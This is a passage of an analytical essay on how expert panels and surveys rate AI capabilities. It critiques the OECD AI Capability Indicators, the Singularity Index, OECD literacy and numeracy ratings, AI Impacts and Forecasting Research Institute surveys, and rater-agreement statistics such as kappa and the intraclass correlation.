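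The problem-solving ratings also cast doubt on whether tasks have a single order of difficulty. Language models met some of the requirements of level 3, such as solving problems stated in ordinary language, but the OECD team placed them at level 1 because they were brittle. Rule-based programs were superhuman at logistics planning and reached level 2. If the "harder" tasks are easier for one kind of system, a single level can't summarise what both kinds can do.

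### Rating language models on the Language scale

The Language scale shows how the experts arrived at a level. Level 1 covers long-solved problems. The OECD's general example of a solved problem is how Google Search retrieves information. Level 3 requires a system to understand and generate meaning reliably, draw on knowledge from many bodies of text, and show advanced logical and social reasoning. The system must also process text, speech and images, support diverse languages, and adapt through repeated rounds of learning. Level 5 covers all of human language ability, including critical thinking. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* (OECD, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who explains things clearly and adapts feedback to students with different skills, backgrounds and ways of learning.

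The experts compared the best language models of November 2024 with level 3. They credited the models with knowledge of the world, a range of languages and the ability to improve through further training. But they also found that the models lacked well-formed analytical reasoning, "hallucinated" (stated false information as fact) and could not learn dynamically. They therefore placed the models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The OECD published a rating of 3 because it judged that the models had most of the abilities that level 3 describes.

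The models were rated 3 because the overview chapter requires a system to show most aspects of a level consistently and reliably. But the methodology chapter of the same report says that AI at a given level can simulate *all* aspects of the capability up to that level. Under that rule, the models would fail level 3 because it includes advanced logical reasoning, and their rating would fall to 2.

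Even the looser rule leaves much to the rater's judgment. The description of level 3 doesn't indicate how much each ability counts, so given the same facts about GPT-4o, a rater who thinks reasoning is the most important part of language could give it a 2 and one who values breadth could give it a 3. A second panel might well have published a different number, and the OECD would have had no rule for deciding which panel was right.

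The creativity scale raises a similar question. Its level 3 description includes generalising skills to new tasks and integrating ideas across domains. The OECD's example, AlphaZero, clearly produced original play, with surprising strategies in chess, shogi and Go. But it learned each game in a separate training run, so it is less clear what ideas it carried from one domain to another.

### Limits the OECD acknowledges

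The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree with its ratings in the beta version or with how it distributed capabilities across the five levels.

The most obvious weakness is that the ratings were already seven months old at publication. The experts had considered an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They judged it still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD left o3, DeepSeek's R1 and the AI agents of 2025 to the next edition. AI has become far better at reasoning since then, so the table above is no longer a guide to current systems.

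The human baseline also varies, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD lists this as an issue to clarify. Until it does, level 5 is a higher standard on some scales than on others.

The abilities also overlap, and the scales rate the difficulty of the same advance differently. Suppose a new model could evaluate its own knowledge critically and never hallucinated. The Metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3, but the Language scale puts critical thinking at level 5, and the Knowledge scale puts the end of hallucination at level 5. The OECD attributes this to different views of how difficult the problem will be to fix, and says future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

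Ratings of level 3 for language and level 2 for metacognition do not show that AI was better at language, because nobody has established that the levels of the two scales are equally demanding. Comparing ratings on the same scale at two dates is safer, provided the level descriptions and the placement rule stay the same.

All nine ratings fall at level 2 or 3, which the OECD says is an indirect result of how it built the scales. The lower levels describe what AI has already achieved, and the upper levels describe what it has not. Experts who write a scale this way will almost inevitably place AI somewhere in the middle, whether it is close to human ability or very far from it. The ratings alone therefore can't support the launch article's conclusion that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", which also needs support from the descriptions of the abilities AI lacks.

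The set of scales could also change. The OECD drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta release. If AGI requires level 5 on every scale, each new scale makes it harder to reach, and a consciousness scale might make it impossible to verify.

The OECD considers the indicators too broad for evaluating specific AI applications and recommends them for spotting larger shifts in work and education. This restriction is sensible, since a hospital that wants to know whether a program can read its scans would learn almost nothing from a level 3 rating for vision.

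### The 2026 update and the monthly panel

As of June 2025, the OECD planned to make the first update in early 2026. It also planned a standing panel of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, whose members regularly give their views on statements about economic policy. The OECD would recruit members during 2025 and start monthly surveys in 2026, mainly on capabilities that public benchmarks do not cover. A workshop on new tests for the poorly covered levels would follow in 2026, and development of the tests would start in 2027.

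As of early December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have published new ratings or any results from the panel. In early 2026, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version. It listed two priorities for the year, keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks, and did not mention the panel. For the second priority, the team presented a database of occupations at an OECD conference on 1 April, and *The OECD AI exposure measure* followed on 26 May. In mid-2026 that measure was the main new item on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page. Unless the OECD revised the ratings for the exposure measure, "current" AI in it means AI as of November 2024.

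The OECD may have done unreleased work on the update or the panel. But without a second set of ratings, nobody can check whether the scales register progress. AI improved a great deal in those two years, so a new round would be a useful test. If the levels barely moved, the scales would be too coarse or the experts too slow to change their minds. If the levels moved a lot, the new ratings would show which scales they moved on and whether the experts could justify the changes from the descriptions.

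Marko Tešić, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke, who are on the OECD's list of people who developed, reviewed or advised on its indicators, have since worked on a design that would be easier to keep current. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), they and two co-authors write that human judgements of what models can do "quickly become outdated".

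Their method starts from existing benchmark questions. A language model uses written criteria to grade each question from 0 to 5 for how much it demands of each of 18 capabilities, such as working memory. The researchers then estimate the level of demand at which an AI system starts to fail. They compare this to the high jump, where knowing that someone can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, since the attempts may all have been at low heights. A new model only has to answer the questions, which are already graded.

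Experts still contribute, but mostly on subjects they know firsthand. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational domains which capabilities their own work requires, reasoning that people know their jobs better than they know an unfamiliar AI system. Their criteria all use the same kind of human baseline, in which most adults could meet a level 1 demand and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. The researchers set these levels by intuition, not from population data.

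This looks like a better approach where good questions exist. But the original reason for asking experts about AI still applies, because a grading scheme provides no information when nobody has written the tests.

### The Singularity Index

Frontier Watch is much smaller and newer than the OECD's project. Its publisher, Q16 PBC, is a public benefit corporation founded by Jeff Caruso, who has written a book on cyber warfare. Caruso presented Frontier Watch's Singularity Index in July 2026 as a first attempt with real limitations.

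Caruso argues for the index on the grounds that the best-known predictions come from people who profit when others believe them. One of Caruso's examples is Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away. By mid-2026 he put it about two years away and explained that his first figure had been deliberately long. Q16 has no AI model of its own, but it does have a commercial interest because it gives away the basic reading and sells the underlying analysis. Caruso discloses this interest and argues that it rewards accuracy. That may be true over many years, but in the short run a subscription service about superintelligence probably also benefits when superintelligence seems close.

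The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the distance to superintelligence already covered. Caruso calls it a hybrid of quantitative signals and expert judgement. Each respondent scores the most advanced AI in the world alone, without a group discussion, so that people do not anchor on one another's answers. Five domains make up the score:

- the reasoning frontier, which has the largest weight
- capability trajectory
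- autonomy and self-direction
- recursive capability improvement, meaning AI that improves AI
- infrastructure and computing power

Two further topics appear as context and do not affect the score: governance and containment, and strategic competition and diffusion. Frontier Watch reports the median and spread of the answers and updates them when a round of questions ends, not in response to news.

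The score rightly leaves out governance, because better laws would not change how close AI is to superintelligence. But the same reasoning would exclude at least two of the five domains. Capability trajectory measures how fast AI is improving, and computing power is a resource for further progress. If companies doubled their data centres and no model improved, the score could rise even though AI was no closer to superintelligence. These two domains would suit a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

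In a forum comment about the project, Caruso also described the number as "an aggregated probability judgment" rather than a reading on a capability scale, which does not fit a share of distance. The probability that AI will arrive can differ widely from the share of the distance it has covered. An expert who thinks that AI has covered 90% of the distance and that the last 10% is impossible would give a share of 0.9 and a probability near 0. Another who thinks it has covered 30% and is certain to get there would give a share of 0.3 and a probability of 1. If respondents are unsure which quantity to report, the median mixes the two.

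No reading goes public until at least ten qualified people have responded. Ten is a small number for a median, because replacing one panellist can move it substantially. Suppose the scores are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, at 0.50, although nobody gave an answer near 0.50. If the person who answered 0.40 drops out and someone who answers 0.60 joins, the median becomes 0.60. The index would appear to show AI covering a tenth of the distance to superintelligence, when only one panellist had been replaced. Publishing the spread would help readers see how divided the panel was, but they still could not tell that a change in membership had moved the median.

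In July 2026 the dashboard displayed a preliminary reading, while Caruso was still assembling the first full round and described the pool of respondents as small. Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* (2026) then scheduled the first full cycle for 1 to 31 October, after a practice round in September. It asked for volunteer panellists who do not work at the laboratories under assessment and can spare perhaps a few hours a quarter. Other volunteers, called scouts, collect papers, incidents and demonstrations between cycles. If the panellists all rely on what the scouts collect, their errors will not be independent, even if each panellist scores separately.

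Q16 does not appear to have published a result from the October cycle by early December 2026. For now the Singularity Index is a design with a provisional number, and it has no track record to count for or against it.

### What each project publishes

| | OECD indicators | Singularity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Nine separate levels | One number, with a spread |
| Top of the scale | Human equivalence | Superintelligence |
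| Instrument | Level descriptions public | Available to qualified experts on request |
| Weights | None, as there is no total | Public only in that reasoning counts most |
| Individual ratings | Not public | Never public, by policy |
| Panel members | Names public | May stay anonymous |
| Latest full round | November 2024 | None public by early December 2026 |

The OECD's ratings are much easier to check than the Singularity Index. Anyone can compare a current robot with the OECD's description of level 3 for manipulation and argue that the rating should change. Researchers can also submit evidence through an online repository. A critic of the Singularity Index can object to its choice of domains, as Caruso invites people to do, but can't recompute the score without the exact weights and the answers.

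Respondents who hope to work at an AI company may be more candid if they are anonymous, but anonymity doesn't require withholding the ratings. Frontier Watch could release each person's scores without names, though some people in a panel of ten might be recognisable. The OECD could similarly publish how many experts favoured each level. Without such data, outsiders can't calculate how well the raters agreed. The OECD doesn't even report whether its experts were split, including on language, which it describes as a borderline case. The Singularity Index would be more transparent about disagreement if it publishes the spread of ratings as planned.

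The OECD does not publish an overall figure for its nine ratings. They average 2.44, which is 36% of the way from level 1 to level 5. This average is a poor summary because the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, and a level may not mean the same on every scale. If the experts had rated language at 2 instead of 3, the figure would have been 33%, even though the language models could do the same things.

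## What the experts are asked and how they understand it

Before it wrote its nine scales, the OECD asked computer scientists a more concrete question, which was whether AI could answer each item on the literacy and numeracy tests from its Survey of Adult Skills. About 250,000 adults had taken these tests. The OECD collected ratings in 2016 and again in 2021 using the same test items, so a change in the ratings should have reflected a change in AI. The literacy ratings rose, as expected, but the numeracy ratings fell, even though AI was very unlikely to have become worse at arithmetic.

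The tests use everyday material. In one literacy question, test-takers read a newspaper article with two bar charts and identify which countries fall within a given range. In one numeracy question, they use a salesperson's mileage log to calculate how much the employer owes for the last trip, multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily sum.

Nobody had built an AI system for these tests, so the experts had to imagine one. The OECD asked them to consider techniques already covered in the research literature, and to suppose that a team had one year and USD 1 million to adapt those techniques to the test (*Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, 2023). In 2021 it also asked them to imagine just two systems, one for all 57 literacy questions and one for all 56 numeracy questions.

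### How votes became a score

In 2016, 11 experts answered Yes, Maybe or No at a two-day workshop. In 2021 another panel of 11, six of them from the first panel, filled in an online survey. It asked how confident they were that AI could carry out each task, with options of 0%, 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75%, 100% and "Don't know". The OECD turned the answers into a score in three steps:

1. It counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and dropped the other answers.
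2. It labelled each question solvable or unsolvable according to the majority of the remaining votes, and left out questions with no majority.
3. It reported the solvable questions as a share of all the questions it had labelled.

The answer scale mixes what AI can do with how sure the expert is. An expert might choose 50% because they are certain that AI would get a question right half the time, or because they have no idea whether it would. The main score doesn't count either answer.

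The majority rule can also turn a small change in the panel into a large change in the score. Suppose 11 experts agree that narrow tools could answer 90% of the questions and that a general system could answer 10%. If six rate narrow tools and five rate a general system, the majority rule gives a score of 90%. If one of the six switches to rating a general system, the score drops to 10%, while the average of all the ratings falls only from 54% to 46%.

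The OECD had used averages in its report on the 2016 pilot. When it recalculated both rounds using averages, AI's numeracy rating still fell, but by less on the harder questions. A single vote had decided the majority on many of those questions.

### Literacy up, numeracy down

The literacy score rose from 55% to 80%. It stayed at 100% on the easiest questions and rose from 20% to about 70% on the hardest. The increase is plausible because researchers introduced large pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT between the two rounds.

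The ratings alone are weaker evidence of progress than the reported p-values suggest. The OECD calls the rise in experts' average ratings of AI's literacy skills significant, with p-values of 0.08 for the full panels and 0.05 for the six people who rated twice. Those figures match one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10.

The numeracy score fell by 14 points, to 66%. It fell by 19 points on questions at the second-highest difficulty level and by 35 points on the hardest. The test has only six of the hardest questions, and the 2021 experts reached a majority on five, so each of those five counted for 20 points. The OECD itself called the decline "implausible" and thought AI's numeracy had probably changed little.

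The discussion after the 2021 survey showed the main reason the experts disagreed. Some had pictured a separate tool for each kind of question, trained on many similar examples. Others had pictured one system that could reason about any everyday numerical problem, including problems not in the test. The first group gave the mileage question high ratings because a team could train a system to read such tables. The second group agreed that this was possible, but gave low ratings because they doubted that anyone could combine it with solutions to all the other questions.

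The two groups disagreed much less about AI itself. Both seemed to accept that a set of narrow tools could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was beyond the technology of the time.

The choice between the two readings made an enormous difference for AI in 2021. The designers of the adult test never had to make that choice, because an adult who can work out one mileage claim can almost certainly work out another.

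The same ambiguity affected literacy. Some experts thought a system could find answers by matching the wording of a question to a passage, while others thought it would have to understand the text. This caused fewer problems than in numeracy because the experts found the literacy questions similar to benchmarks they already knew. The numeracy questions used a wider mix of graphs, images, tables and maps, and researchers had paid them less attention.

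### The six experts who rated twice

Comparing the same experts in both rounds removes the effect of changes in the panel's membership. The figures below are the share of numeracy questions to which each expert answered Yes, excluding uncertain answers.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +29 |
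| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | −68 |

Their average rose from 58% to 67%. The increase is far from statistically significant, mostly because of Rus. The average for the other five rose from 56% to 80%, although it is risky to drop an awkward case after seeing the results. The majority score for all six rose at every level of difficulty, including from 54% to 93% on the second-hardest questions and from 20% to 60% on the hardest.

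Rus did not think that AI had deteriorated. He explained that he had assumed a more general system in 2021 than in 2016, which also lowered his literacy rating. A rating can therefore drop by 68 points because the rater has read the question differently. In a panel of 15, a drop of that size lowers the average by 4.5 points.

This shows that an index can move without any change in AI, but not that different readings caused the whole 14-point fall. Since the returning experts' score went up, the fall must have come from replacing the five people who left with nine newcomers (five in 2021 and four in 2022). Four of the five lowest raters were newcomers. They may have had the general system in mind, or been more pessimistic about the same system. The OECD also suggests that the 2016 panel overestimated AI's numeracy because there was so little research to go on. The published ratings can't separate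 these explanations.

This also affects how much weight the literacy result deserves. If other experts became stricter as Rus did, AI actually improved by more than 25 points. We trust the direction of the literacy result mainly because other evidence also shows progress in language processing, and we reject the numeracy result because it conflicts with what we know, so the panel adds little to what we already believed.

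### What the OECD changed

The OECD recruited four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy test again in September 2022, with better instructions. They received a description of the skills the test measures and nine example questions of varying difficulty. They also had to describe, and then rate, one system that could take the whole test.

The specialists said the task was clear and no longer disagreed about the range of questions, but their ratings still differed. One was negative about almost everything, one was mostly positive and two were in between. As a group they gave scores similar to those of the original 11 experts, though 12 points lower on questions at the second level of difficulty. Because the OECD changed the experts, the date and the instructions at the same time, nobody can tell what effect the instructions alone had.

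The remaining disagreement came largely from the allowance of one year and USD 1 million, which turned a question about current capabilities into something close to a one-year forecast. Mathematical reasoning was improving so fast in 2022 that three of the specialists thought a team could build a successful system within the year. The specialist with the lowest ratings instead judged the techniques that existed at the time, but agreed that AI would probably succeed within a year.

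The budget limit was also a problem. Some of the original experts said a budget of more than USD 10 million would be enough to master the literacy test, while others said no budget would help without a breakthrough. For its later study of occupational tasks, the OECD dropped the limits on time and money and allowed any amount of development with established techniques. Raters now have to judge how much an unlimited budget could achieve.

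Baret and colleagues report that experts in the later studies, which used a similar framework document and a prompt to imagine one integrated system, better understood what they were rating. Some misunderstandings still became apparent only in the group discussions. The organisers invited experts to revise their ratings afterwards. Many said in the meetings how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey, so the published scores include ratings that experts had said they would change.

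The experts never agreed well enough on the numbers, even where they agreed in words. The project turned towards direct measurement, partly because the experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings anyway.

The OECD could have fixed this more simply by asking two questions about each test item: whether a tool built for that kind of item could answer it, and whether a single system for all everyday numerical problems could. Judging by the discussions, the experts would have agreed fairly well on both. Explaining one reading at greater length was bound to work less well, because some experts found the other more natural.

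### Every task and every occupation

Surveys with far more respondents have the same problem. The clearest case is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, published in September 2026, in which the forecast for when AI could do every task was 2042, but the forecast for every occupation was 2098.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. This is a reason for caution about both dates, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigns respondents to different questions at random, so the people who saw each milestone should be similar.

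However, the two questions differ in more than one word. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows several others about particular jobs, and thinking through examples may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have counted physical work only under occupations, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines rather than the date when the machines could do the work. The 56-year gap therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

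The gap was wider in earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations in the 2023 survey, a gap of 69 years, and the gap in 2022 was about 104 years. Counted from the year of each survey, however, the wait for occupations was about four times the wait for tasks in all three rounds (3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 times). Either question therefore gives a similar measure of how fast expectations are changing, though neither gives a reliable date.

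AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the media and others have reported the task figures, which give the earlier date, far more widely than the occupation figures. It proposes a single estimate that combines the two. This would prevent people from picking the date they prefer, but the two answers should be nearly equal and are decades apart, so their average is hard to interpret.

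The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. People asked for odds of "1 in X", and shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who really meant a tiny chance would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair point about its own survey, but it doesn't explain the 750,000-fold difference between the two medians.

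### The panel that could choose only three futures

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and skilled forecasters. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes.

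Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey's lowest option, labeled "slow", described too much progress. Bouchard thought it described AGI or something close to it, and that respondents who expected AI to stagnate had nothing to choose. The label might also lead all respondents to expect more progress.

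Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that would match best, so someone who expected stagnation could still choose "slow". Other questions in the survey allowed for much less progress, and a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that he saw no sign in the answers that most respondents thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress for a minimum. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a framing effect from only one version of a question.

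Murphy is right that the question had a valid answer for everyone. But an expert who expected no progress and one who expected AI to do half of those software jobs would both have chosen "slow", so the result can't show how many held each view. Bouchard has the better argument about whether the options shifted people's expectations, since the institute would have to try other options to find out. Murphy did say that the panel includes some tests of framing.

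The exchange also showed how differently people read the same text. Bouchard saw near-AGI in the slow scenario, while Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already achieved it.

Bouchard later raised a separate problem with how the institute reported its results. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but it reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In response, the institute changed its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

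### How an index can test its questions

The easiest way to check how experts understand the questions is to interview a few of them before the survey. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to talk aloud as they answer and to say what they think each question means. The OECD learned about the narrow and general readings only after its experts had submitted their ratings, but a few interviews beforehand would probably have revealed both. The Singularity Index could use interviews to find out whether a panellist who answers 0.6 means a share of the distance to superintelligence or a probability.

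Interviews can also show how much of the disagreement comes from experts reading the question differently. Suppose a share p of the panel reads it one way, the rest read it another way, and the two groups' average ratings differ by d points. The difference between the groups then adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance of the ratings. If the panel splits evenly and the averages are 60 points apart, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3,600 = 900. If the total variance is 1,000, the difference between the groups accounts for 90% of it, and the organisers should rewrite the question before they recruit more experts.

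An index's designers can also split its panel randomly in half and give each half a different wording. The OECD could do this with its two conflicting rules for placing AI at a level. Half the experts could rate language models under the rule that requires most aspects of a level, and the other half under the rule that requires all of them.

Wording effects are hard to detect with small panels. If experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 35 points on a 100-point scale, splitting 11 experts into groups of six and five gives a standard error of 35 × √(1/6 + 1/5), or about 21 points. Only a wording effect of more than about 40 points would stand out. With 700 people in each group, the standard error would be under 2 points. With a small panel, it is better to give every expert both wordings and compare each person's two answers. Rus, for example, might have answered 70% for narrow tools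 and 2% for a general system on the same day. However, people who see both wordings may try to be consistent.

Surveys usually repeat their questions to make rounds comparable, and AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical since 2016. But an expert can read the same words differently five years later, so an index should also repeat a question whose answer can't have changed. In 2021 the OECD could have asked its returning experts to rate the AI of 2016 again. If Rus had then rated it near 2%, after once rating it 70%, the OECD would have known that his standard had changed and by roughly how much.

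## Who the experts are and how far they agree

The OECD's numeracy score for AI fell because new panel members gave harsher ratings than the experts they replaced. The choice of experts can therefore change an index even when AI's capabilities stay the same.

Baret and colleagues suspect that specialists in language processing may underrate AI on questions with pictures because they haven't heard of advances in computer vision. The OECD drew its later core group from a wider range of fields, including psychology and labour economics. Psychologists can help describe a human ability, but they have little basis of their own for rating a robot hand and will probably defer to the roboticists.

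An expert's field seems to matter less for forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on a panel of 339 experts. They found small differences between the groups that were rarely statistically significant. Most of the questions were about the adoption and effects of AI, so the result may not apply to detailed ratings of what AI can do.

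The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. In the same project, 96 of the 881 policy specialists on the recruitment list completed a survey (11%), but only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals did (3.5%). Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers by age, experience, employer and other characteristics, which barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents who share the same characteristics. Murphy and colleagues also note that respondents to a 2018 survey of AI researchers had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that both traits were associated with expecting AI to advance sooner.

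Many panels grow by referral. Murphy and colleagues invited 172 people whom other invitees had recommended, and their entry requirements excluded only seven of those who enrolled. Referral is a sensible way to find specialists, but people tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect. Members of such a panel will probably share more of their reading, and more of their mistakes, than the same number of experts chosen independently.

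### Staff of AI companies

The Singularity Index excludes people who work at the laboratories it assesses, because of their financial interest. But Caruso's examples of that bias are all public statements by chief executives, such as Elon Musk, who moved a predicted date from 2025 to 2026 while his company xAI was raising billions. Researchers can't use anonymous ratings to impress investors. Subtler biases remain, since employees often own shares and may have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

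However, insiders use models before the public does, and they know how many failed attempts preceded a successful demonstration. How much this knowledge matters depends on what the index rates. The OECD's early studies covered techniques already described in the research literature, which an outsider could know as well as anyone. The Singularity Index rates the most advanced AI in the world, which may well be an unreleased model, but its panel excludes the people who have used it. Its panellists may therefore all underrate AI.

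Including insiders doesn't guarantee they will share what they know. Baret and colleagues found that experts in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because they had to keep business secrets.

Murphy and colleagues found a large gap between their panel and the heads of the leading laboratories, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Most panellists expected slower progress. The industry professionals among them answered much like the rest, so working in the industry is evidently not enough to produce the leaders' views. We cannot tell from the gap whether the leaders were better informed or had more reason to sound confident.

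I think an index should include company staff and publish their median separately from the outsiders' median. If the two match, the conflict of interest matters little. Otherwise, readers can see how much they differ and judge for themselves.

### The OECD's recruitment experiment

In 2022 the OECD tested whether a larger panel would give different results. It used 20 science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. Twelve of its regular experts rated AI on them, and the project team then tried to recruit many more people.

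As Baret and colleagues describe, the team listed 170 experts in 19 countries. The regular experts had recommended 119 of them, and the team found the other 51 through laboratory websites, conference lists and similar sources. It also recruited 19 graduate students. The first e-mail asked the experts only whether they were interested, because people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Forty-four replied. The team assigned them at random to four groups of 11 and offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a report, the third both and the fourth neither. Every student was eligible for EUR 250.

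Only 33 people completed the survey, of whom 18 were experts (11% of those on the list) and 15 were students. Offering both money and co-authorship worked best. More than half of the group offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of the group offered only co-authorship. This is weak evidence because each group had only 11 people. Six completions against two would match those proportions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The offers also came too late to influence the 126 experts who never answered the first e-mail.

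The reply rate was 29% for referred experts and 20% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Baret and colleagues stress the value of referrals because 77% of the experts who replied had been referred, but so had 70% of all the experts on the list.

OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) compares the two groups' average confidence that AI could answer the questions:

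| Questions | 12 regular experts | 33 new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that more experts do not add value and went back to small groups of people it knew, which was reasonable given the cost of recruitment. But the comparison is weaker evidence for small panels than the OECD suggests. On the hard questions, the gap grows to 11 points. Judging by how much individual experts varied, its standard error is roughly 5 points, so the gap is near the limit of what chance would explain. The larger group was also an odd standard of comparison, because nearly half of its members were students and the regular experts had recommended 13 of its 18 experts. Two groups with the same contacts and the same reading would tend to give similar answers whether or not they were right.

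### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Researchers usually report agreement between raters with one of two statistics. *Kappa* is for categories such as Yes and No. It subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same proportion of Yes answers but at random. Suppose two experts agree on 86 of 100 questions. If each says Yes to half of the questions, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.72. If each says Yes to 90 of them, pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.22. A panel that thinks AI can do nearly everything can therefore have a low kappa even when its members agree on most questions.

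The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = σₜ² / (σₜ² + σᵣ² + σₑ²)

where σₜ² is the variance between the things rated, σᵣ² the variance due to some raters being more lenient than others, and σₑ² the remaining error.

*MedSkillAudit* (2026) reports how far two experts agreed when they assessed 75 add-on skills for AI agents in medical research. The intraclass correlation was 0.30, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27. The experts chose the same overall grade for 37% of the skills and came within one grade of each other for 75%. Agreement was poor even though both experts had a concrete product to examine.

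A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the things rated were very similar. If the two error variances add up to 200, the correlation is 0.67 when the variance between the things rated is 400 but 0.11 when it is 25, even though the raters are equally careful. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the quality of AI-written analyses, and the estimated correlation was −0.15. Negative estimates can occur in small samples when the rated outputs differ little. The two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI agent being compared.

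The same problem would affect the OECD's capability scales. If every expert rated every scale at 2 or 3, the intraclass correlation could be close to zero even though no two experts differed by more than one level. The statistic does not apply to the Singularity Index's headline number because there is only one thing to rate.

Experts can disagree often but predictably. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health from 1 to 5. Of the 170 responses that one expert rated 4 for keeping appropriate boundaries, another expert rated 163 as 2. Statistical models of raters can correct for a stable difference like this, but they can't determine which expert has the right standard.

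### How far the OECD's experts agreed

Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low in the OECD's studies. Experts' average ratings on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 14.5 to 17.3 points in literacy and science. In numeracy, the standard deviation was 22 points in 2016. It rose to 35 in 2021, when the experts split over how general a system to imagine, and fell to 24 in 2022, after the OECD clarified the instructions.

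The experts were also often unsure. In most rounds, at least a fifth of the panel gave uncertain answers to between 39% and 54% of the questions. The exception was numeracy in 2021, where the figure was 18%. The experts disagreed most in that round, so their confidence doesn't show that their answers are reliable.

The experts agreed more in discussion than in their ratings. In 2016, for example, they agreed that AI had trouble with questions that combined text, pictures and numbers. One reason is that in a meeting, experts can tell each other about results they have missed. I suspect another is that it is easier to agree in words, because two people can both accept that AI "has trouble" with such questions when one expects it to fail 30% of them and the other 80%. The OECD was right to report the discussions, but if it publishes the ratings, agreement in discussion can't replace agreement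 on the ratings.

Baret and colleagues concluded that expert judgement "has limits" as a basis for measures of AI. They expected that repeating the ratings every two to five years would be very difficult with a large panel, if feasible at all, and would take more time and money than they had first thought even with a small one. The project then turned to direct measures and used experts mainly to choose and interpret them. It kept expert ratings for areas without good tests, although its studies suggest that experts do best at rating AI in heavily researched areas, where tests are most common.

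### Surveys, rounds and discussions

The main procedures for collecting expert judgements differ in how much contact they allow between experts.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | How the group's answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent survey | None | Organisers take the average or median |
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Experts revise their answers, then organisers average them |
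| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | A discussion between two private rounds | Organisers combine the later estimates, using weights |
| Facilitated discussion, such as the Sheffield method | A meeting with a trained facilitator | The group reaches a consensus |
| Cooke's classical model | Usually none | Organisers weight experts by their results on test questions |

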